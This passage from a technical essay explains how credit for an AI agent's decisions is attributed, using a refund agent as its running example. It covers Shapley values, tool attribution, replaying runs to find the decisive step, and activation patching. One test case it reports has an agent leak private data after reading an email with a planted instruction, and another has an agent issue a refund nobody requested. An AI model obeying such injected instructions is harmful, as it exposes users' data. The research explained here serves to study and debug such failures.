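When a decision compares a weighted sum with a threshold, computer scientists call its Banzhaf values, together with one number that records how often the decision is positive overall, its Chow parameters. If we write +1 for a refund and −1 for no refund, the extra number is the average over all 16 coalitions. Seven end in a refund and nine don't, so it is −1/8. As Bennett and colleagues explain, C.-K. Chow proved in 1961 that the exact parameters determine the threshold function completely. An auditor who had these five numbers, and knew that the agent compared a weighted sum with a threshold, would in principle know its choice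 for every coalition. The proof doesn't show how to recover the rule, though, and exact recovery is computationally intractable in general.

When no single weight dominates, the Chow parameters are also nearly proportional to the weights. Credit for the decision should therefore differ most from credit for the score when a few strong facts determine the decision, and the difference should almost disappear when there are many weak facts, provided the agent actually adds them up.

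### What the answer depends on

The choice of value function affects the division of credit most. With the gentler sigmoid as the target, the Shapley values for the refund probability are 0.40, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.10. The request gets about 3.9 times as much credit as the membership, compared with three times when the target is the score and five times when it is the decision. As the curve gets steeper, the Shapley values approach the ratio 5:3:3:1. Integrated gradients stayed at 3:2:2:1 whatever the steepness, because its path raises all four facts together, while the Shapley calculation adds each fact in full, one at a time.

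For policies trained by reinforcement learning, which learn to act from rewards, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes three quantities to explain: the probability of an action, the total reward the agent should then expect (its expected return), and a prediction of that return. A feature's credit can depend on which quantity is explained. If two actions lead to equally good results, a feature that determines which one the agent takes gets a lot of credit for the action and none for the return. The amount of computation also differs. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) proposes using random orders of the features to explain actions and predictions, but estimates returns with standard reinforcement learning methods.

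The baseline can change the answer just as much. Suppose that whenever C is absent from a coalition, the investigator substitutes the statement that the parcel arrived on time, worth −2 points. The late parcel now makes a difference of four points, and its credit rises from 1/4 to 7/12. The request falls to 1/4, and the ratings and the membership get 1/12 each. The late parcel now appears to be the main cause, even though the agent hasn't changed.

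Some coalitions are also unlike anything the agent would meet in use. Half the coalitions in the refund example have no customer request. An investigator could keep the request in every coalition and divide credit among only the other three facts. The ratings and the late parcel would then get 1/2 each and the membership nothing, because either of the first two is enough once the customer has asked.

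But that restriction would hide the unrequested refund that BCD produces, which is the source of the membership's 1/12. The case is realistic, since a customer may well write only to ask where a parcel is. It seems better to judge partial contexts one by one, and to replace missing parts with plausible text, than to exclude them all.

### Credit for tools

The tools available to an agent can also be the players. In AgentSHAP, Horovicz runs the agent on one prompt with different subsets of its tools and compares each reply with the agent's reply when it has every tool. The value of a subset is the cosine similarity of the two replies' embeddings, which is close to 1 for texts with similar meaning. The software always tests removing each tool by itself, then adds random subsets. With eight tools, it needs about 130 runs instead of the 256 needed to test every subset.

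Horovicz tested this with GPT-4o-mini on prompts from API-Bank, a benchmark with working tools. Across three repetitions on nine prompts, with three tools available, the credits had an average cosine similarity of 0.945. Removing the tool with the most credit lowered the similarity of the reply by 0.67 on average, while removing the tool with the least credit lowered it by 0.05. When Horovicz added four unrelated tools to the original three, the expected tool received an average credit of 0.53 and the unrelated ones 0.07. The expected tool received the most credit on six of seven prompts.

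The tests are small and rather easy. Three tools have only eight subsets, and each prompt, such as a sum to calculate, had one obviously suitable tool. The removal test is also partly circular, because the credits were computed from the same single removals and similarity measure. Horovicz acknowledges that the method doesn't measure how tools work together, covers only single replies, and ignores the order of calls.

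AgentSHAP measures how much a reply depends on the available tools, not why the agent called one of them. Without the refund tool, the support agent would have to write that it can't pay, so the tool would get a lot of credit. That credit doesn't show whether the request or the old ratings led to the payment. Text similarity is also only a rough measure of whether two actions are the same. "I have refunded your order" and "I have not refunded your order" share almost all their words, and an embedding may place them close together.

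In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) keep the agent's answer fixed, remove one tool's output from the record, and measure how much the answer's average log-probability per token falls. This avoids comparing texts. If a later tool used the removed output, they run the chain again without it. They then average the results over many requests of the same kind and keep only the highest-scoring tools. On a benchmark with 15 tools, this left 2.8 to 6.8 tools on average and raised the accuracy of all eight models by 3.8 to 25.0 points compared with offering every tool.

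This is good evidence that such scores help developers prune a list of tools. But the scores measure how much a tool's output supports the answer, and that output exists only after the agent has made the call. Explaining the call requires treating the parts of the context that came before it as the players, and the call or its probability as the value.

### Credit for irrelevant facts

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations because the standard method can give credit to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction.

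*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a two-feature example that could describe a support agent. If a customer asks for a refund, the agent pays it. Otherwise, the agent escalates the case if the customer complains about the staff, and sends an ordinary reply if not. The actions are numbered 3 (refund), 4 (escalation) and 0 (reply). When a customer asks for a refund and also complains, the agent pays the refund. The request alone guarantees this, so the complaint is irrelevant.

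In the standard method, the investigator fixes the facts in a coalition, lets the others vary, and takes the average output as the coalition's value. Here each of the other facts is equally likely to be present or absent.

| Facts fixed | Average action number |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| Request | 3 |
| Complaint | 3.5 |
| Both | 3 |

The request adds 0.5 if it comes first and −0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. The complaint adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5, and it receives all the credit even though it is irrelevant.

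The problem arises partly because the action numbers are only labels, so their average means little. If escalation had the number 1, the request would get 1.125 and the complaint 0.125. But the problem also occurs in yes-or-no classifiers, which don't allow this choice of numbers. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 such classifiers that have four yes-or-no features and don't always give the same answer. In 62 percent of them, an irrelevant feature got more credit than a relevant one for at least one input. Across all inputs to all the classifiers, this happened about 10 percent of the time. In 1.9 percent of the classifiers, an irrelevant feature got the most credit for at least one input.

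The same two researchers prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that such classifiers exist for any larger number of features. They also found irrelevant features outranking relevant ones in two previously published decision trees, for about 20 percent of inputs in one and about 17 percent in the other.

The complaint's credit comes from situations that didn't occur. The average includes customers who haven't asked for a refund, and for them a complaint makes a difference. Someone interested in the agent's general habits might accept that, but it is misleading in an explanation of this refund, where the customer did ask.

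*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) later traced the problem to the value function instead of the Shapley formula. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) describes a simple change, which replaces the output with 1 if the agent makes the same choice as in the actual case and 0 if it doesn't. The values in the table become 1/2, 1, 1/2 and 1, so the request gets 1/2 and the complaint gets 0. This fixes the example but can't fix the problem for yes-or-no classifiers, because with only two outputs the new value is either the old average or 1 minus it, and the credits can at most change sign.

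A stricter value function returns 1 only if the coalition guarantees the choice whatever the other facts are. Adding a fact can never undo a guarantee, and adding an irrelevant fact never creates one, so irrelevant facts get no credit. The refund example did not need this stricter function because adding facts never cancels the refund, so every coalition that produced the refund also guaranteed it.

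The stricter function treats all insufficient coalitions alike, however close they are to being sufficient. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) therefore gives a coalition partial value according to how many minimal flipping sets it blocks. These are the minimal sets of facts that can be changed to flip the decision, and a coalition blocks one by holding at least one of its facts in place. The refund has four such sets, AB, AC, AD and BC, which give Shapley values of 3/8, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. These values match the points only by coincidence, since at a cut-off of 5.5 all four facts would get 1/4.

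These repairs work for decision trees and other small classifiers, where software can check every possible input, but nobody can check every text that might appear in the rest of an agent's context. An investigator can at least use the agent's actual choice as the value and then test directly whether a highly credited passage ever changes that choice while the request stays in place.

### What the credits can't predict

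A customer told that the late delivery earned a lot of credit might conclude that a later delivery would have earned a larger refund. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such conclusions can be no better than guesses. Their result covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, the most widely used Shapley method. (Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function.)

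Even with only one feature, the credit it receives doesn't show how the score would respond to a further change in that feature. Suppose an agent's score depends on how many days late a parcel is, with a baseline of 0 days. In one agent, the score rises steadily from 0 to 4 at five days and keeps rising. In another, it rises from 0 to 6 at three days and then falls, passing 4 at five days. Completeness requires the credit at five days to be 4 in both cases, because that is the whole change from the baseline. Yet one more day would raise the first score and lower the second.

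The theorem generalizes this to any two ways the output might respond to a feature near the actual input, such as rising and falling. Whatever rule a user applies to the attribution, its worst-case chances of recognizing each response add up to at most 1, which is the total a coin flip achieves.

The theorem holds under several conditions. The feature must vary over a continuous range, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values. The baseline must include values outside the neighborhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to include ones that behave in the chosen way near the input and vary freely elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can. The user must rely on the attribution alone. The theorem fails for linear models, because their credits reveal the slopes.

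The theorem concerns the worst case, so the methods could still work well on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of tables and images. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing on both questions. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

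The theorem doesn't apply directly to the refund, because each fact has only two values, present or absent. But something similar happens. Every fact gets 1/4 whether the cut-off is 0.5 or 7.5, even though deleting one fact never stops the refund at 0.5 and always stops it at 7.5.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then querying the model many times to answer it. Coalition methods already involve some of this querying. An investigator who has run all 16 coalitions knows what the agent does in each. Reporting only the four averages discards that information, so the table of runs is worth keeping.

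### Measuring how causes combine

Interaction terms recover some of what the averages hide. For facts i and j and a coalition S that contains neither, the interaction is

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

It is positive if the two facts have more effect together than separately, and negative if one can replace the other. The Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over all S, giving each size of S the same total weight. For every pair, the index is +1/3 when the agent needs all four facts and −1/3 when any one fact is enough, so it distinguishes the two agents that had identical credits.

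At the actual cut-off, the index is −1/3 for the ratings and the late parcel, because either is enough for a refund once the customer has asked. It is also −1/3 for the request and the membership, because either is enough when the ratings and the late parcel are both present. The index is +1/6 for each of the other four pairs.

These are also averages, and they can hide as much as the original credits. The request and the ratings have an interaction of +1 when no other fact is present, because neither is enough by itself. When the late parcel and the membership are present, the interaction is −1, because either the request or the ratings is then enough. The index is +1/6, which doesn't show that the interaction varies this widely.

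Harsanyi dividends give a fuller account. A coalition's dividend is its value minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions it contains. For the refund, the three minimal sufficient sets, AB, AC and BCD, each have a dividend of +1, while ABC and ABCD each have −1. The negative dividends correct for overlap, since ABC contains both AB and AC but still produces only one refund. Dividing each dividend equally among the coalition's members gives the Shapley values. The request, for instance, gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 − 1/4 = 5/12.

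The dividends preserve all the information in the table of runs, so the list of dividends is as long as the table. Forty passages form 9,880 groups of three alone, and few investigators could estimate a dividend for every group of every size. Estimating them all is practical with a handful of players. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to an agent's instructions. It found 183 violations of submodularity, the rule that a component adds less when more of the others are already present. Developers who add whichever component helps most at each step can therefore miss the best combination. In the refund example, the same procedure would stop at the first step because no single fact produces a refund.

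When interactions are small, leave-one-out is accurate and takes far fewer runs than Shapley values. Zhang and colleagues prove that if no relevant interaction between two tools exceeds β in magnitude, adding up the effects of single deletions predicts the effect of removing r tools with an error of at most β × r(r − 1)/2. In the refund example, adding up single deletions predicts that removing both the request and the ratings would have no effect, but removing both stops the payment. The error is 1, the largest the bound allows, because the interaction between those two facts is −1 in the full context.

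## Which earlier step committed the agent to its action?

So far the refund agent has received all its facts at once and decided in a single step. Most agents decide over several steps, and part of the context at each step is text that the agent wrote earlier. Suppose a support agent looks up a customer's order (step 1), writes a note that the customer should get a refund (step 2), calls the refund tool (step 3) and sends a confirmation (step 4). The agent pays the refund at step 3, but by then the note is in its context, and an agent that has just written such a note almost always pays. A developer who wants to prevent such refunds has to change whatever led to the note.

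People who label the step responsible for a failed run tend to choose the last one. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that always choosing the last step, without reading the run, matched 67 to 96 percent of the labels they examined. But the last step is often a poor place to intervene. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol to correct one step in each of 62 failed runs, then let the original agent continue. The corrections raised the agent's success rate by 45 percentage points when GPT-6.1 Sol could choose the step, and by 28 when it had to correct the last one.

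To study such runs, Shah writes a run as a chain:

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y].

The state sₖ is all the information available to the agent at step k, including its instructions, the tool descriptions and the full history. The action aₖ is a random draw from the agent's policy, π(· | sₖ), which gives the probability of each action in that state. The tool then returns oₖ. At the end, the developer's rule gives the outcome a score y from 0 to 1. Here y is 1 if the agent paid the refund and 0 if it didn't.

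### Running the agent again from each step

Shah's software, Causal Agent Replay, restores the recorded state at a step, applies one of five operations and lets the agent continue. Most of the operations test a specific suspicion, for example by forcing the agent to write that no refund is due. Shah searches for the decisive step by resampling actions from the same model, because this operation doesn't require a suspicion to start with.

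For each step k, the software keeps the recorded actions before k, redraws action k and runs the agent forward many times. Since the recorded run ended in a refund, the effect of step k is

effect(k) = 1 − P(refund | redraw step k).

Suppose the agent always looks up the order the same way, writes a note in favor of a refund with probability 0.6, and always follows its note.

| Step redrawn | Refund rate afterwards | Effect |
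|---|---|---|
| 1. Order lookup | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2. Note | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3. Refund call | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Confirmation | 1 | 0 |

The lookup never varies, but it has the same effect as the note because a run that restarts at step 1 also redraws the note. Any irrelevant step before the note would score 0.4 for the same reason, so we can't tell from the size of an effect where the agent decided.

Shah selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, and calls it the point of commitment. In the example, this step is the note, because redrawing anything after the note no longer prevents the refund.

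The answer can depend on the number of runs. Suppose the agent reconsiders at step 3 and doesn't make the call 3 percent of the time. With 30 runs from that step, about one should end without a refund, which is too few to exclude zero, so the rule selects the note. With 1,000 runs, about 30 should end without a refund, the interval excludes zero, and the rule selects the call, although its effect is less than a tenth of the note's. Too few runs can also hide real effects. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) compared an agent's actions with alternatives in simulated household tasks and ran each action 16 times. Only 3 of 172 steps had an effect whose interval excluded zero.

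Reporting how the refund rate changes from one row of the table to the next seems more informative. The rate is 0.6 before the lookup, 0.6 before the note and 1 before the call, so the note adds 0.4 and the lookup and the call add nothing. These differences add up to the whole effect and require no further runs. However, each difference combines the effect of an action with the effect of the tool result that followed it. If the rate had jumped after the lookup, the investigator would still have to find out whether the cause was the agent's choice to look up the order or the content of the record.

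### When a failure takes two bad steps

Suppose an agent pays a wrongful refund only if it misreads the delivery date at one step and skips the page of exclusions at another. In the recorded run, it made both mistakes. Each time the agent resamples one of these steps, it makes that step's mistake with probability 0.3, regardless of what happened at the other step.

If we keep one mistake and redraw the other, the refund rate falls from 1 to 0.3, so each step appears to have an effect of 0.7. The two effects total 1.4, although there is only one refund to explain. If we instead measure each mistake with the other step redrawn, keeping the mistake raises the refund rate only from 0.09 to 0.3, so the effects are 0.21 each and total 0.42. As the mistakes become rarer, the first total approaches 2, which counts the blame twice, and the second approaches 0, which assigns almost none.

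The Shapley value averages the two measurements and gives each step 0.455. The total, 0.91, equals the drop in the refund rate when the agent redraws both steps.

Shah tested this on a synthetic model in which the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, while a third step was irrelevant. The Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the first two steps and about 0 for the third. They totaled 0.909 before rounding, compared with an exact value of 0.91. Redrawing one step at a time overcounted, as it does in the example. The point-of-commitment rule would select only the later mistake. That shows when the refund became unavoidable, but a developer could have prevented it by fixing either mistake.

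In another synthetic test, the second of three steps was decisive, and the rule selected it. Shah built the right answer into both tests, so they show that the calculations work when the model's assumptions hold, but not how well the method works on real agents, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

Real runs also pose a problem because their steps aren't independent. To compute Shapley values, the software sometimes has to keep the recorded refund call while redrawing the note before it. This can put a refund call after a note that no refund is due, a history the agent would hardly ever produce.

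### Separating decisions from luck

Reinforcement learning researchers have long studied the credit assignment problem, which is how to divide credit among the steps of a run. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) illustrates it with an agent whose first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the agent's last action determines whether it gets a reward, while on the luck branch a coin toss determines this regardless of the last action. If a run on the luck branch ends with a reward, the last action deserves no credit, but several established methods give it some.

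The method replaces some of the recorded actions with draws from a baseline policy and replays the run. While the replay's state matches the recorded run's, it keeps the recorded actions and results, including random outcomes. Once the states differ, it draws new actions and results.

This would also remove most of the confusion between the lookup and the note. Suppose a redrawn lookup leads to the recorded state nine times out of ten. In those nine cases the recorded note and refund follow, and in the tenth the agent writes a new note. The effect of the lookup is then 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, instead of 0.4. For a language model, however, the state includes the exact wording of the history, so changing a single word creates a new state and the replay redraws everything that follows. An investigator could treat two histories as equal if they agree on the relevant facts, but someone would have to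 decide which facts are relevant.

The credits also depend on the baseline policy. In one example, an agent in a small maze takes 13 steps to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Compared with random actions, nearly every step got similar credit. With a baseline that heads for the goal by the shortest path but ignores walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit, because the baseline would have taken them too. The credit went to picking up the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the baseline would have missed. The experiments used small simulated worlds like this one, so it is unclear how well the method would work for language models.

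When several agents work together, the effect of one agent's action can also pass through the others. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (ICML 2025) splits the effect of an action into the part that runs through all the agents' later actions and the part that runs through changes in the environment. It then uses Shapley values to divide the first part among the agents. Suppose a support agent marks a parcel as lost. If a payment agent reads this and pays, the effect runs through that agent's decision, but if the mark triggers an automatic payment, it runs through the environment. The distinction could matter for accountability, since a developer would fix the payment agent in the first case and the payment rule in the second.

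### Repairing a step instead of redrawing it

Redrawing reveals only the mistakes that an agent sometimes avoids. If the agent skips the exclusions page every time, the refund rate stays at 1 wherever the investigator restarts the run, so no step appears to have any effect. To find a habitual mistake, the investigator has to replace the agent's action with a better one.

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, do this for every step of a failed run except the final answer. A language model proposes three corrected versions of the step, each with only small edits, and the software recomputes the steps that follow. The step's Causal Responsibility Score is

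CRS(sᵢ) = 1 if at least one correction of sᵢ turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise.

They repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 percent.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 330 | 52.4% |
| MBPP (programming) | 488 | 41.2% |
| SealQA Hard (questions that require web search) | 146 | 21.9% |
| MedBrowseComp (medical web research) | 335 | 44.5% |

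These repairs are weaker evidence about causes than the score's name suggests, because Bonagiri and colleagues ran the corrected version only on the programming tasks. On the others, a language model judged whether the corrected run would have succeeded. A manual check of 30 repairs on each of the two web benchmarks confirmed 91 percent of the clear cases on SealQA Hard and 86 percent on MedBrowseComp.

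The model that proposed the corrections was also given the right answer, though it was instructed not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues withheld the answer, the success rate of individual corrections fell from 63 to 41 percent on SealQA Hard and by 6 points on MedBrowseComp, but didn't fall on the other two benchmarks. A correction can therefore succeed by adding information the agent never had, which is little evidence that the original step was at fault. They also report a precision of 68 to 84 percent for the score, but they count a flagged step as correct if some correction of it flips the outcome, which is also the condition for flagging it. The precision figure therefore can't confirm that the step caused the failure.

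A repaired run may also succeed by chance, because the agent gets a second try at everything after the correction. Canale and Soulis subtract this chance:

causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after repeating the original action at the same step.

They estimate each rate from five continuations. Their 62 failed runs were ones that rarely recovered when the agent repeated its first irreversible action. But when the agent restarted from a randomly chosen step and repeated what it had done there, it succeeded 27.7 percent of the time. Without the subtraction, someone who picked steps at random would seem to have found the cause of more than a quarter of the failures.

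Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Cascade*, openly use outside evidence to repair failed runs. They check the agent's claims against scientific literature and the web, replace false ones with verified corrections, and rerun the agent from that point. This repaired 65 of 141 failed runs on questions about proteins. They call the replaced claims the root cause if the rerun gives the right answer. This test would again count a lucky rerun as a success.

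An investigator can also test a step by blanking it out, which doesn't require knowing what the agent should have done. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, took conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and replayed the user's recorded messages. At least one such replacement improved the result in 63.7 percent of 237 conversations, although about 58 percent of the replacements changed nothing. A model's own earlier text can evidently make its later answers worse. But the replay doesn't capture how a real user might have responded to "Acknowledged".

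A failed run may be repairable at several steps. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and refunds the wrong amount at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the amount could repair the run. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction turns failure into success, which here is step 5. Shah's rule would select step 40 if resampling that step sometimes produced the right amount. The earliest step is more useful for finding where a failure began, and the latest for deciding where to place a final check. The earliest-step definition is also more vulnerable to chance, because restarting early gives the agent more opportunities to recover regardless of the correction.

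In many failures, no single action made success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif looked for the earliest change to a shop's or airline's database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failed customer-service runs contained such a change. In the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while it could still have completed the task. An auditor who insists on finding a decisive step in such a run will probably name the moment the agent gave up.

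### Revealing the history piece by piece

Qian and colleagues look for the decisive step without rerunning the agent. They reveal the components of its history, C₁, C₂ and so on, to the model in order and compute the log-probability of the action that the agent eventually took:

ψᵢ = log p(action | C₁, …, Cᵢ), gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁.

The gain gᵢ is large if the action becomes much more likely when component i appears. In the paper's example, an agent issues a refund that nobody requested. If the refund becomes much more likely when the memory of highly rated refunds appears, that memory probably led the agent to issue it.

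Revealing the history in order can show a component's influence that deleting it from the full history would hide. Suppose the agent reads the memory and then writes, "I should refund this customer." If an investigator deletes the memory but leaves that sentence, the refund remains almost as likely as before, and the memory seems unimportant. Qian and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how much the memory raises the likelihood of a refund before the sentence appears.

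But the order of the facts also affects the credits. The table shows the gains for the refund agent with four facts and the gentler sigmoid, first in the order request, ratings, late parcel, membership, and then in reverse.

| Fact | Gain, original order | Gain, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 2.81 | 0.44 |
| Ratings | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Late parcel | 0.40 | 1.83 |
| Membership | 0.05 | 0.98 |

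The gains total 4.48 either way, but the request gets more than six times as much when it comes first. Early facts gain more because the refund is still unlikely when they appear. Averaging the gains over every order would give Shapley values for the log-probability. Using the actual order is easier to defend when a later component exists only because of an earlier one, as with a thought prompted by a memory, than when software happened to paste four facts into the context in that order.

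The gains also depend on when the agent would normally act. If the agent always looks up the order first, an immediate refund call may be very unlikely right after a customer's message, even if the agent is certain to pay eventually. The order record then gets a large gain only because the refund call usually comes next. Shah's reruns avoid this problem by measuring whether the agent pays at any later point.

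Once they have found the components with the largest gains, Qian and colleagues score each sentence s inside them:

Drop(s) = log p(action | history) − log p(action | history without s),

Hold(s) = log p(action | s alone) − log p(action | history).

The history here ends with the component in question. Drop is high if removing the sentence makes the action less likely, and Hold is high if the sentence alone is enough to make the action likely. The method ranks sentences by the sum of the two scores, which cancels the full-history term. The ranking therefore compares the action's likelihood given only that sentence with its likelihood given everything except that sentence.

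The method was tested on eight runs by Llama 3.1 70B, seven designed for the study and one taken from the GAIA benchmark. In one designed case, a financial assistant with instructions to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The largest gain came from an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. In another designed case, an agent leaked private data after reading an email with a planted instruction, and that instruction was the highest-scoring sentence.

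Five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and Qian and colleagues kept only those that all five had marked. The method's top-ranked sentence was among them 94 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for leave-one-out and for ContextCite. With so few runs, just two passages could account for that gap. Since the designers built most of the cases around an obvious influence, the results show that the method finds influences a reader would also notice, but not whether it finds less obvious ones.

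### Tools that can't run twice

Rerunning an agent repeats whatever its tools do. If an investigator restarts the support agent from its note 30 times with the real refund tool, the agent will pay the customer again in about 18 of the runs. Shah uses simulated tools and leaves tools with real side effects out of scope.

If the only question is whether the agent pays, the software can stop each run when the agent proposes the refund call, before the application executes it. This doesn't help if the agent must do something irreversible first, such as cancel the order. The software could return the recorded result of the cancellation, but only if the agent makes the same call again, because there is no recorded result for cancelling a different order.

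*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that replays only one decision. It gives the model the original context and an edited one at the same point in the run, then compares what the model does next. The replay stops there, so it causes no further side effects and no later differences confuse the comparison. Computing Qian and colleagues' gains doesn't require running any tools either. But neither method can show that a choice at step 5 led to a wrong refund at step 40.

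An investigator needs a copy of the environment to follow an action to its consequences. Canale and Soulis built a simulated online shop in which refunds, emails and stock changes are only entries in a data structure. Before each test, their software repeats the recorded actions from the beginning and checks that every result matches the original. Real services are harder to restore. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* notes that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services make it necessary to save snapshots of the environment and random seeds, which the text of a run doesn't contain. A shop that wants to be able to replay disputed refunds would therefore have to save its database at each step of every run, because it can't know in advance which refunds will be disputed.

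## What inside the model decides between calling a tool, answering and refusing?

Replaying a run can show that the refund agent's decision was settled when it wrote its note, but not what in the model's computation produced the note. With an open-weight model, an investigator can change the model's internal numbers partway through a computation and see whether its choice changes. The investigator only needs the model's next token, so no tool has to run.

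A language model computes that token in layers. At every token position it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it in two stages. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the combined information at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into logits. An activation is the set of numbers the model computes at one layer and position, or in one component such as an attention head.

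### Copying part of one run into another

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes to match the first run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. The first uses a "clean" prompt and stores the model's activations. The second uses a "corrupted" prompt that leads to a different output. The third repeats the second with one activation replaced by its clean value. For example, a model might continue the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If patching one activation changes "Rome" to "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark.

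The choice of corrupted prompt affects the result. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the landmark with adding random noise to its embedding. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in patching effects around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from swapping. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it would not normally reach, which is also the concern with ungrammatical deletions.

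What activation patching tests also depends on the direction of copying. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behavior, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the original activations were necessary. When components are patched one at a time, only the second test finds two components that must both work, and only the first finds two that are each enough on their own.

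Suppose that four components in the refund agent each add one fact's points to the total, and that the corrupted run contains none of the facts. No single fact is enough for a refund and none is necessary, so neither test finds any of the components. The investigator would have to patch them in pairs.

Real models have similar redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads that take over when another head is disrupted. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect on the logits. The remaining 30 percent still shows in the logits but may well be too small to change the choice.

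### What to measure after a patch

The simplest measure is whether the top-ranked token changes, known as a top-1 flip. It would count all four patches to the refund agent as having no effect. The alternative is to measure the difference between two logits, usually as a share of the gap between the two original runs:

share restored = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted),

where LD is the logit of the clean run's answer minus the logit of the corrupted run's answer. The refund agent's margin can stand in for LD. It is 3.5 in the clean run, −4.5 in the corrupted run and −1.5 after the investigator restores the request's component, so the patch restores 3/8 of the gap.

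Heimersheim and Nanda warn that top-1 flips can also exaggerate a component's importance. When many components contribute, the one that pushes the total over the threshold appears solely responsible. They prefer the logit difference for exploring a model, partly because each component adds to the residual stream and so contributes roughly linearly to the logits, whereas probabilities and log-probabilities saturate.

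But a logit difference can rise even when the logit for the tool call doesn't. Suppose the marker that opens a tool call has logit 5 and an ordinary reply has logit 3 in the clean run, while in the corrupted run they have 1 and 5. The difference falls from 2 to −4. A patch to the corrupted run that merely disrupts the model might lower the reply's logit to 2 and leave the marker's at 1. The difference is now −1, so the patch seems to have restored half the gap, although it hasn't made a call more likely relative to the rest of the vocabulary. Checking the two logits separately shows that only the reply's changed.

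For an all-or-nothing choice, it makes sense to report both the logit difference, which shows partial effects, and whether those effects were large enough to flip the choice.

### Estimating patches with gradients

Each patch takes a separate run, which adds up quickly in a model with thousands of components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. If e is a component's activation and L is the chosen measure, then

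effect of patching ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e,

with the slope taken in the clean run. This needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023), an early test of these estimates, compared them with true patching effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The two agreed poorly, with an R² of 0.27 (1 would be a perfect linear fit). Even so, on two of three tasks, ranking connections by the estimates was better than a method that used real patches at recovering the mechanisms researchers had worked out by hand.

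The estimate follows a straight line where the true response is curved, so it can be too low or too high. For the refund agent with the gentler sigmoid, the slope at a score of 8 predicts that removing the request's 3 points lowers the refund probability by 0.09, but the true drop is 0.35. If only the request and the ratings are present, the score is 5, and the predicted drop is 0.71 while the true one is 0.55. Because the sigmoid saturates, the slope understates the request's influence when the agent is confident and overstates it near the threshold.

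Some measures make the estimate useless. If L is the distance between the patched and clean outputs, it is at its minimum in the clean run, so the slope there is zero for every component. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using measures such as the logit difference.

More recent methods learn from many interventions rather than one slope. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives every component a score and repeatedly picks at random how many components to keep. It largely replaces the lower-scoring components with their values from another run, then adjusts the scores so that the model still gives its original answer. The method scored 5.6 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared with 1.95 for the next-best entry.

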